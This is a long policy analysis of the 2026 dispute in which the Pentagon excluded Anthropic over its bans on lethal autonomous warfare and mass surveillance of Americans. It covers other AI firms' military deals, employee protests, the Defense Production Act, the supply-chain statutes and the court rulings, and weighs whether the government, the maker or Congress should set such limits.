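Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon began to demand "any lawful use" terms after OpenAI had dropped its general ban and Google had later dropped its pledge.

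OpenAI loosened its limits further in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 February that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes, and that xAI had also agreed to some classified work. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic that afternoon. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits.

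OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but it soon had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). After protests from its staff and the public, OpenAI hastily added the surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American.

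Meta publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them. Its licence used to forbid military use and espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and later extended it to allied countries. Days before the first exception, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta had no way to enforce the ban against them, so the ban had mainly restrained American agencies and contractors, who had reason to obey a licence. Gary Marchant finds the same lack of enforcement in soft law generally.

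xAI never had a comparable ban to give up. It signed its own agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, also for up to $200 million. Its willingness to do classified work without special limits mattered more than the size of the contract, since it gave the Pentagon at least one alternative before the talks with Anthropic broke down.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes those talks in detail. Anthropic had never fully applied its ordinary usage policy to the Pentagon. Since March 2025 it had supplied national security customers with dedicated models called Claude Gov. By January 2026, the policy for these customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass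 surveillance of Americans.

The July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon kept these terms. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform for staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two bans.

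On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the same demand of every supplier in a memo on AI strategy, which set out the "any lawful use" requirement under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department was by then pressing four leading developers to accept such terms, even for weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The memo also made a compromise with Anthropic harder, because an exception that officials could earlier have granted in an ordinary negotiation would now have been an exception to the secretary's own policy.

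Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon official Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei gave different reasons for banning lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. He thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This objection would weaken as models improved. His objection to mass surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that existing law was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible, a problem that would grow as models improved.

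In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models and were not meant to second-guess the department's operations. Michael asked him to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concludes that the argument was mainly over who decides how the military uses advanced AI, not over access to Claude.

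A meeting on 4 December was one of two incidents that made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department there that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He later cited this as evidence that the company wanted a role in approving operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably dislike having to phone a supplier, even if the supplier meant the offer as a concession.

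Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or the model's competence. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

### From ultimatum to exclusion

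The argument had also become public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either exclude it from government work or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two bans.

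Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

President Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

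Civilian agencies acted quickly, though they had taken no part in the argument about weapons. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Over the following week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and parts of the Commerce Department removed or suspended it. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Claude within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies.

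Negotiations still continued for a few days. Amodei wrote in early March that the two sides had been having productive conversations about work that respected the two bans, or about a smooth handover if they could not agree. Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation (Fortune, 2026). Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

### What the refusal achieved

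Anthropic kept its word, but the Pentagon could replace it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month to start replacing the Anthropic products that American forces were then using in operations in Iran. The government had declared Claude a security risk while relying on it in combat operations.

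The 180 days ran out on 1 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Claude, and that the work on Palantir's Maven had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. The Pentagon finished the changeover in early October, about seven months after the exclusion. It used Claude during the changeover, so the refusal never left it without a capable model.

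How much quality it lost is less clear. Michael said that officers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Belfiore reported that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS the change had not hampered operations. Both men had an interest in presenting the change favorably. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems. But that official was mainly complaining that GenAI.mil users could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email, restrictions that a better model would not have removed.

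Some parts of the administration may have wanted Anthropic back, but the Pentagon kept it on its blacklist. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the government was not entirely aligned on the company.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any of the conduct it objected to. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the department was defending a principle, and the two bans barely restricted it in practice. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because the contracts signed in 2026 may govern much better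 models later.

The spokesman's assurance about surveillance is weaker than it sounds. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed pictures of people's lives. "Any lawful use" language would permit this, although many people would call it mass surveillance. Anthropic's ban on surveillance therefore covered something already technically feasible, unlike its ban on autonomous warfare, which mostly covered what Claude could not yet do well.

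The clearest benefit of the refusal may have been its effect on OpenAI. Altman had to defend his contract just after a rival had given one up, and customers and staff could easily compare the two companies. The amended contract appears to guarantee that the government will not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, according to Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and other clauses could weaken the guarantee.

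Google did not get the same benefit. Its agreement two months later says its technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Bullock and other experts think this creates no enforceable duty. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, called the terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Google's deal also attracted less public attention. If publicity improved OpenAI's terms, one company's refusal may improve its rivals' terms only while people are still comparing them with it.

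The outcome largely fits the view that a supplier's bargaining position decides whether its limits hold, since the Pentagon could wait out one company once others had agreed. It also gives some support to the view that military usefulness decides this. Anthropic had already agreed to intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which armed forces plainly wanted, and at least one of the two limits it kept covered a use that was not yet practical. Neither view explains very well why the Pentagon fought so hard over uses it said it did not want. A principle was at stake for Hegseth too, and he described the company's limits as an attempt to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

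### Employee protest in 2018 and 2026

Staff at AI companies also objected in 2026, but with less success than Google's staff had in 2018.

| | Google, 2018 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, February 2026 | Google, April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatures** | About 4,000 | More than 330 | More than 560 at first, about 1,000 by early May |
| **Demand** | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Follow Anthropic's lead | Refuse classified military work |
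| **Other protest** | About a dozen resignations | At least one senior resignation at OpenAI after its deal | Several employees criticised the deal in public |
| **Result** | Google left Maven and pledged not to build weapons | Both companies made classified deals, and OpenAI amended its terms | Google kept its deal |

Support at Google fell more sharply than the number of signatures did, because the company grew. Its parent, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 by 2026. Roughly one employee in 21 signed the Maven letter, while one in 190 had signed the 2026 letter by early May. Some of the difference arose because employees knew little about the 2026 deal. Google did not tell its staff that it was negotiating, and a DeepMind researcher said that many still had not heard of the deal after it was signed. News of the deal came out only hours after the letter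 did, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, so the protesters had almost no time to gather support beforehand.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks layoffs have weakened employees' position. She also says Google learned from 2018, when staff organised on internal mailing lists and an internal social network. She says it later shut down the network and many of the lists. Current employees add that AI is reducing the number of people their industry needs, which makes a threat to resign less alarming.

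The work has also changed. Maven needed engineers to adapt Google's technology to drone video, and in 2018 a small group of engineers also refused to build a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts. Google could not easily supply the Pentagon if its engineers refused to do this work. Gemini, by contrast, is a general-purpose model that Google would build even without military contracts. An engineer who objects to its military use would have to stop working on the company's main product, and the Pentagon could still use the existing version. Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

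Google also had less to lose in 2018. Maven was reportedly worth as little as $9 million at the start, and nobody in government had threatened to punish the company for leaving. By April 2026, Google's executives had seen what happened to Anthropic and could argue, as their predecessors could not, that refusing would put the whole business at risk. The 2018 protest therefore shows that employees could change a company's decision when military pressure was weak, but not whether they could do so against a determined customer.

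In a joint letter, Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, which they said would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". They correctly saw that one company's refusal would achieve little if the Pentagon could turn to another. But they could promise only their own support, and xAI, which had already agreed to classified work, had no part in the letter.

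Protest still had some effect at OpenAI, which renegotiated its contract after staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and a senior employee left. It is hard to separate the influence of staff from that of customers. Google's customers had little reason to care about its subcontract for analysing drone video in 2018. OpenAI's staff and customers improved the terms of a deal they could not stop, and better terms may be a more realistic aim for employees than cancellation when other suppliers are available.

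### Developers in China and Europe

American officials often defend "any lawful use" by pointing to foreign rivals. Chinese developers have little room to refuse their armed forces, since a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work and the government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military. Yet the licence for some models from the Chinese company DeepSeek once forbade military use "in any way", a stricter written rule than that of any American developer covered here. In 2025 DeepSeek released newer models under a standard open licence without that rule, and Reuters later found its models mentioned in Chinese military procurement documents. Because DeepSeek published the models' weights, the army would not have needed the company's help to use them under either licence.

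Leading European developers have mostly sought defence work. The German company Helsing was founded to build military AI and makes attack drones. It says that it sells only to democracies, but this policy does not restrict how they use its products. The French company Mistral, which makes general-purpose models, began working with Helsing in 2025 and has an agreement to supply France's armed forces. A European developer that refused military work would give up a customer that is looking for an alternative to American companies, and another European developer would probably take the contract.

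The EU's AI Act of 2024 restricts or bans several civilian uses of AI, including some kinds of biometric surveillance, but it excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. According to the Act's preamble, national security is the responsibility of member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Systems sold for both civilian and military purposes must still comply, as must military systems later used for ordinary policing. But a developer that wants to keep its model out of autonomous weapons cannot rely on the Act to bind its competitors. It has to write the limit into its own contract, and a European defence ministry that dislikes the limit can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

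## Whether a government can and should override a company's refusal

Nobody in the Anthropic dispute denied that the Pentagon may change suppliers. The legal argument is about two stronger measures: Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its two bans, and his decision to exclude the company instead under two supply-chain security statutes.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

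Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Its first title lets the government require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. It also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

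The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, mostly with suppliers that want the business anyway. It could probably have used one to get priority over Anthropic's commercial customers in using Claude. It is much less clear that the Pentagon could have made Anthropic supply Claude on terms the company rejected.

The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its two bans are such terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the start. The government could answer that the phrase covers matters like price and delivery, not how a customer uses a product after buying it. It could add that Anthropic had already rewritten its usage policy for national security customers, so its terms were not fixed.

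A demand for a different model would be harder to justify than a demand to delete a contract clause. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and deleting a clause would not remove that training. The Defense Production Act's rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could say that it has never made a version of Claude fit for lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2020 President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never made before, but the company had already agreed to build them with a smaller firm. Anthropic would probably also argue that forcing it to retrain Claude violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. No court has ruled on that argument.

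The government would need a statute that clearly covered its demand. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not authorized the seizure. The Defense Production Act let the government requisition property until 1953, when Congress allowed that power to lapse. The Act's priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not use it to stop engineers from resigning to avoid the work.

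The act therefore works much better for getting more of what a company already sells than for getting something it refuses to make. Most of its powers are temporary, and Congress could use the next renewal to settle whether they extend to a supplier's terms of use.

### Agent Orange and who paid for it

The best-known case of compelled production is Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam to strip forests of leaves and destroy crops. In the 1960s the government used the Defense Production Act to make chemical companies, including Hercules and the much smaller William T. Thompson, supply enough of it. The military specified the formula and how to mark the drums. One ingredient was contaminated with dioxin, which is highly toxic.

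Veterans and their families began suing the manufacturers in the late 1970s, blaming the herbicide for cancers and birth defects. The companies settled in 1984 for $180 million, of which Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million. Some veterans refused to join the settlement, and the court dismissed their claims because the companies had followed government specifications. The same defense might have defeated the claims that the companies settled.

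Hercules and Thompson then sued the government to recover their money. They argued that a customer that dictates a formula implicitly guarantees that the formula is safe, and that a government that compels production implicitly promises to cover the consequences. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that by providing specifications, the government guaranteed only that a contractor could make the product by following them. The guarantee did not cover lawsuits by third parties. Federal law also generally forbids officials from making open-ended promises to pay, so the Court would not assume that they had made one.

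The Defense Production Act provides that nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with an order under it. But Rehnquist read this as "immunity, not indemnity". A company can raise the provision as a defence, and if it loses or settles anyway, the government does not have to reimburse it. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented and would have let the companies try to prove that the government had agreed to bear the risk.

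The manufacturers therefore paid for the settlement, while the government paid disability benefits to many veterans under a separate law. An AI company compelled to supply a model for autonomous weapons would be in a similar position if the weapons killed the wrong people. It would have a good defence in court but no automatic right to have its costs repaid. It could ask for a written indemnity, which another statute allows for unusually hazardous defence work.

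Agent Orange is weaker evidence that the government can force a company to change its product. Both ingredients were already commercial weedkillers, and the lawsuit was about money, so the justices did not have to decide whether the original orders were lawful. As with napalm, the manufacturers faced public anger, which no indemnity would cover.

### The two supply-chain statutes

Hegseth used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, and a supplier has to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that its case there concerned only the newer statute. The two statutes define a supply chain risk similarly, with a few important differences in wording.

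| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who poses the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
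| **Notice to the supplier** | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| **Where to challenge it** | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both statutes require the official in charge to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither definition mentions a supplier's terms of use. Congress passed the older statute because it feared that foreign states and other hostile groups would hide malicious code in military systems. A supplier that openly refuses a contract term does not obviously fit that description, though the newer statute's wording gives the government more room to argue that it covers such a supplier.

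### The California order

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on President Trump's order to every federal agency, Hegseth's order to military contractors, and the designation under section 3252. She found for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Her best evidence came from the Pentagon's four-page justification. In it, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote on 2 March that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two bans had been in place for two years before anyone suggested they were a security risk, and officials did so only after the argument became public.

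The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin did not accept this, partly because government lawyers had said in another filing that the company might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. She reasoned that if this was the government's real fear, signing the Pentagon's terms would not have protected Anthropic.

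Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin decided that this leniency didn't apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. It had banned Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security and told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

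Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to the models once they are on military systems, and the government later stopped relying on the memo's warning. Lin cited an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon must give a Chinese technology firm notice before labelling it a military company.

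Lin read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage and hacking, not open disagreement about a contract. The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. It never explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from the man running the negotiations when it should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic.

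The government did win on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into its models, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could not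 be sure the model would work as needed.

The two courts drew different conclusions from similar events. In California, the government's main example of a refused task came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security work, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the military operation, but Katsas gave more weight to the question having come up at all.

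During oral argument in May, the majority judges had also worried that AI models are unpredictable. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry is a good reason for an army to be careful with any AI model, but it does little to justify excluding one supplier. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in refusing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

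Katsas also rejected the complaint about procedure, reasoning that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then let the company contest them. Whether the notice was prompt is debatable. The Pentagon's letter arrived on 4 March, but Anthropic's brief shows that the formal determination, dated 3 March, did not arrive until 19 March, ten days after the company sued.

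Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In May she had called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it violated free speech, according to law professor Eugene Volokh's post in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that she argued Anthropic did fit the statute's definition of a risk. That argument would have supported the majority, so the summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines.

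The disagreement over the statute is partly about how to read "otherwise manipulate", a general phrase at the end of a list that covers sabotage, malicious functions and data theft. If the phrase covers only similar acts, a supplier that announces its restrictions is not a risk, but if it has its ordinary meaning, building a restriction into a product might be enough to make the supplier one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

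The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what else might count as a risk. The court's reasoning may not extend to every contract dispute, since a company that refuses to lower its price for a radio gives the army no reason to doubt that the radio will work as expected. But many software suppliers build limits into their products, and the ruling gives the Pentagon a way to exclude those suppliers if it decides that the limits make the software unreliable.

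### Did the government punish speech or a refusal?

The two courts contradict each other most directly on free speech. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety and that exclusion seriously harmed the company, but he did not think the campaigning caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term. Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling" did not change Katsas's view, because the same post demanded full access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

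Katsas stressed that the Pentagon had long tolerated Anthropic's opinions, while Lin stressed that it had long tolerated the company's restrictions. Both points are true. But in early 2026 the argument became public at about the same time as the Pentagon began to insist on its new terms, so judging by timing alone, either could have prompted the exclusion.

The documents suggest that officials were angry about both. The result may then depend on what each side has to prove. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required the company to show that speech was a substantial motive, and then the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The courts were also judging different measures. A failed negotiation plausibly explains why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own supply chain, but it is a much weaker explanation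 for why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

### The rehearing request and the California appeal

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. The exclusion therefore stayed in force, although Lin's earlier injunction blocked the other measures.

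On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Vincent reported that the 17 former officials who supported the request pointed out that Congress gave this court exclusive authority over such challenges, so its ruling applies nationwide. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November. Morse expected a rehearing and cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed decisions in favour of the executive.

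In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April. The court put the case on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Any appeal of the August order would also go to the Ninth Circuit.

If both rulings survive, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it can't order those contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. This would remove much of what made exclusion so dangerous to the company. A future government that wants to exclude a supplier would also have good reason to use section 4713, which has the broader definition and now a favourable precedent.

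### The case for elected government

Pentagon officials argue that a vendor should not set rules for the armed forces. In his post announcing the exclusion, Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". Michael objected on more practical grounds, writing that Anthropic's terms would restrict the department "beyond what is in the law" and that asking a company for an exception during an operation would be dangerous.

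Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses. An officer planning an attack needs to know that the software will still work if the plan changes. Thayer thinks Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

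The weakness in this argument is that the executive has great influence over what counts as lawful. Its lawyers interpret surveillance law, often in secret. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore agrees to whatever later officials decide the law permits. The former officials also complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have a mass domestic surveillance capability or how it could use one lawfully.

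Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that its officials still answer to voters, courts and congressional committees, while Amodei answers to a board and shareholders. They can add that an army with ten suppliers could end up with ten sets of rules. These are good reasons not to let a company intervene in a military operation, but they do not show that a company must sell a particular service, or that the government may punish it for declining. An elected government can still make its own military decisions if it has to buy its software from another company.

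A useful test of the Pentagon's position is whether its supporters would accept it under a different government. An "any lawful use" clause does not expire when an administration leaves office. A Republican who trusts Hegseth's lawyers to interpret surveillance law might not trust a Democratic successor's lawyers to apply the same clause to gun owners or anti-abortion activists. The former officials made the same point about exclusion, warning that "this and future administrations" could use the precedent against any company they disliked.

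### The case for letting the maker refuse

Anthropic argues that a manufacturer knows what its product can safely do and may decline to sell it for other purposes. Its usage policy describes the forbidden uses as those "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Similarly, a company that makes ladders can refuse to certify them as scaffolding, even if the customer is an army and scaffolding is legal.

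The comparison works much better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. If Claude cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, that is a fact about the product, and the Pentagon can test it. Anthropic's objection to surveillance rests mostly on gaps in existing law. Many people would agree with the objection, but it is a political judgement, and making an AI model gives a company no special authority on political questions. If companies can describe any political disagreement as a safety problem, and the armed forces depend on only a few of them, their refusals could shape national policy.

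Anthropic's supporters can reply that a company can refuse to sell something without stopping a government from getting it. The Pentagon had other suppliers willing to accept its terms, so Anthropic could not dictate policy. The Pentagon had also signed a contract that contained the two bans, and it could have let that contract expire. Private firms routinely make moral choices about their customers, and a free country usually lets them.

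That reply gets weaker as a supplier gets harder to replace. This puts Anthropic in an awkward position, because its refusal becomes harder to defend the more it would limit what the Pentagon can do.

If a Democratic administration were arming an ally, the best model for planning the deliveries might belong to a company whose owner opposed the war, forbade that use and called it unsafe. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse on principle would have to defend this refusal too, or give a reason for treating it differently that doesn't depend on which side they support.

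A government could reasonably give a company's refusal more weight when it rests on a claim that others can check. Anthropic, for example, could tie its ban on autonomous weapons to a published standard of reliability and agree to lift the ban once a model passes independent tests. It could not do this for surveillance, where a more accurate model might be more dangerous. But even a company that refuses on purely moral grounds should face no punishment beyond losing the work.

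### The case for Congress

Several writers in Lawfare argue that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set these rules. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate the armed forces and control their spending. A statute would bind every supplier and also cover models that the government built itself or downloaded, which a supplier's contract cannot do.

A statutory limit is also more likely than the alternatives to survive a change of government. A new defence secretary can rewrite a directive, and a new chief executive can rewrite a usage policy, but repealing a statute takes another vote in both houses and usually the president's signature. The people a statute restrains would also have had a say in writing it, through their representatives.

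One objection to waiting for Congress is that it may do nothing. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to answer his ultimatum, while Congress can take years over a difficult bill. If both sides wait for a law, the Pentagon can in practice do anything existing law allows until Congress acts. Congress might also write a weaker rule than Anthropic's, or expressly authorise something the company forbids.

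Supporters of a statute can point out that Congress could legislate on AI through the defence authorisation act it passes every year, without finding time for a separate law. Congress's slowness also justifies tolerating company limits for now, but not relying on them permanently. If lawmakers debated and approved autonomous weapons, Anthropic could still decline to supply them, but it could no longer argue that the law had not caught up.

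This is the most convincing of the three positions on surveillance, where the argument is mainly about citizens' rights. It is less convincing on reliability. A statute can require testing or a human decision before an attack, but it can't keep up with each new model's strengths and weaknesses, so the manufacturer's knowledge will still matter.

### What Congress has done so far

Existing legislation mostly requires the Pentagon to disclose information. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. It also states a policy of keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither provision would stop the Pentagon from using a model in the ways Anthropic forbids.

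In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which comes much closer to Anthropic's two bans. It would restrict the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and its use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

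An older proposal addresses part of the surveillance problem without mentioning AI. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to collect. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a law would narrow what "any lawful use" permits, no matter which company's model an agency used.

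Some lawmakers have focused on how the government treated Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, praised Lin's first injunction as "a victory for national security" and called the administration's conduct "punitive overreach" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth’s Designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Opposing that punishment is easier than agreeing on what the Pentagon may do with AI. A law that protected companies from retaliation would let them keep their limits but would not restrict the Pentagon's use of AI.

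A law that limited the Pentagon's own conduct would need a means of enforcement. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had monitored them. People would face the same difficulty in challenging a classified AI system's analysis of their data, unless the law gave an inspector or a court access to the system's records.

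## What a limit is worth once the model is on military networks

A supplier that gets the military to accept a limit on its model cannot easily find out whether the limit is obeyed on a classified network. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two bans in February 2026, the company would have had to trust officers to obey them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for military customers was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

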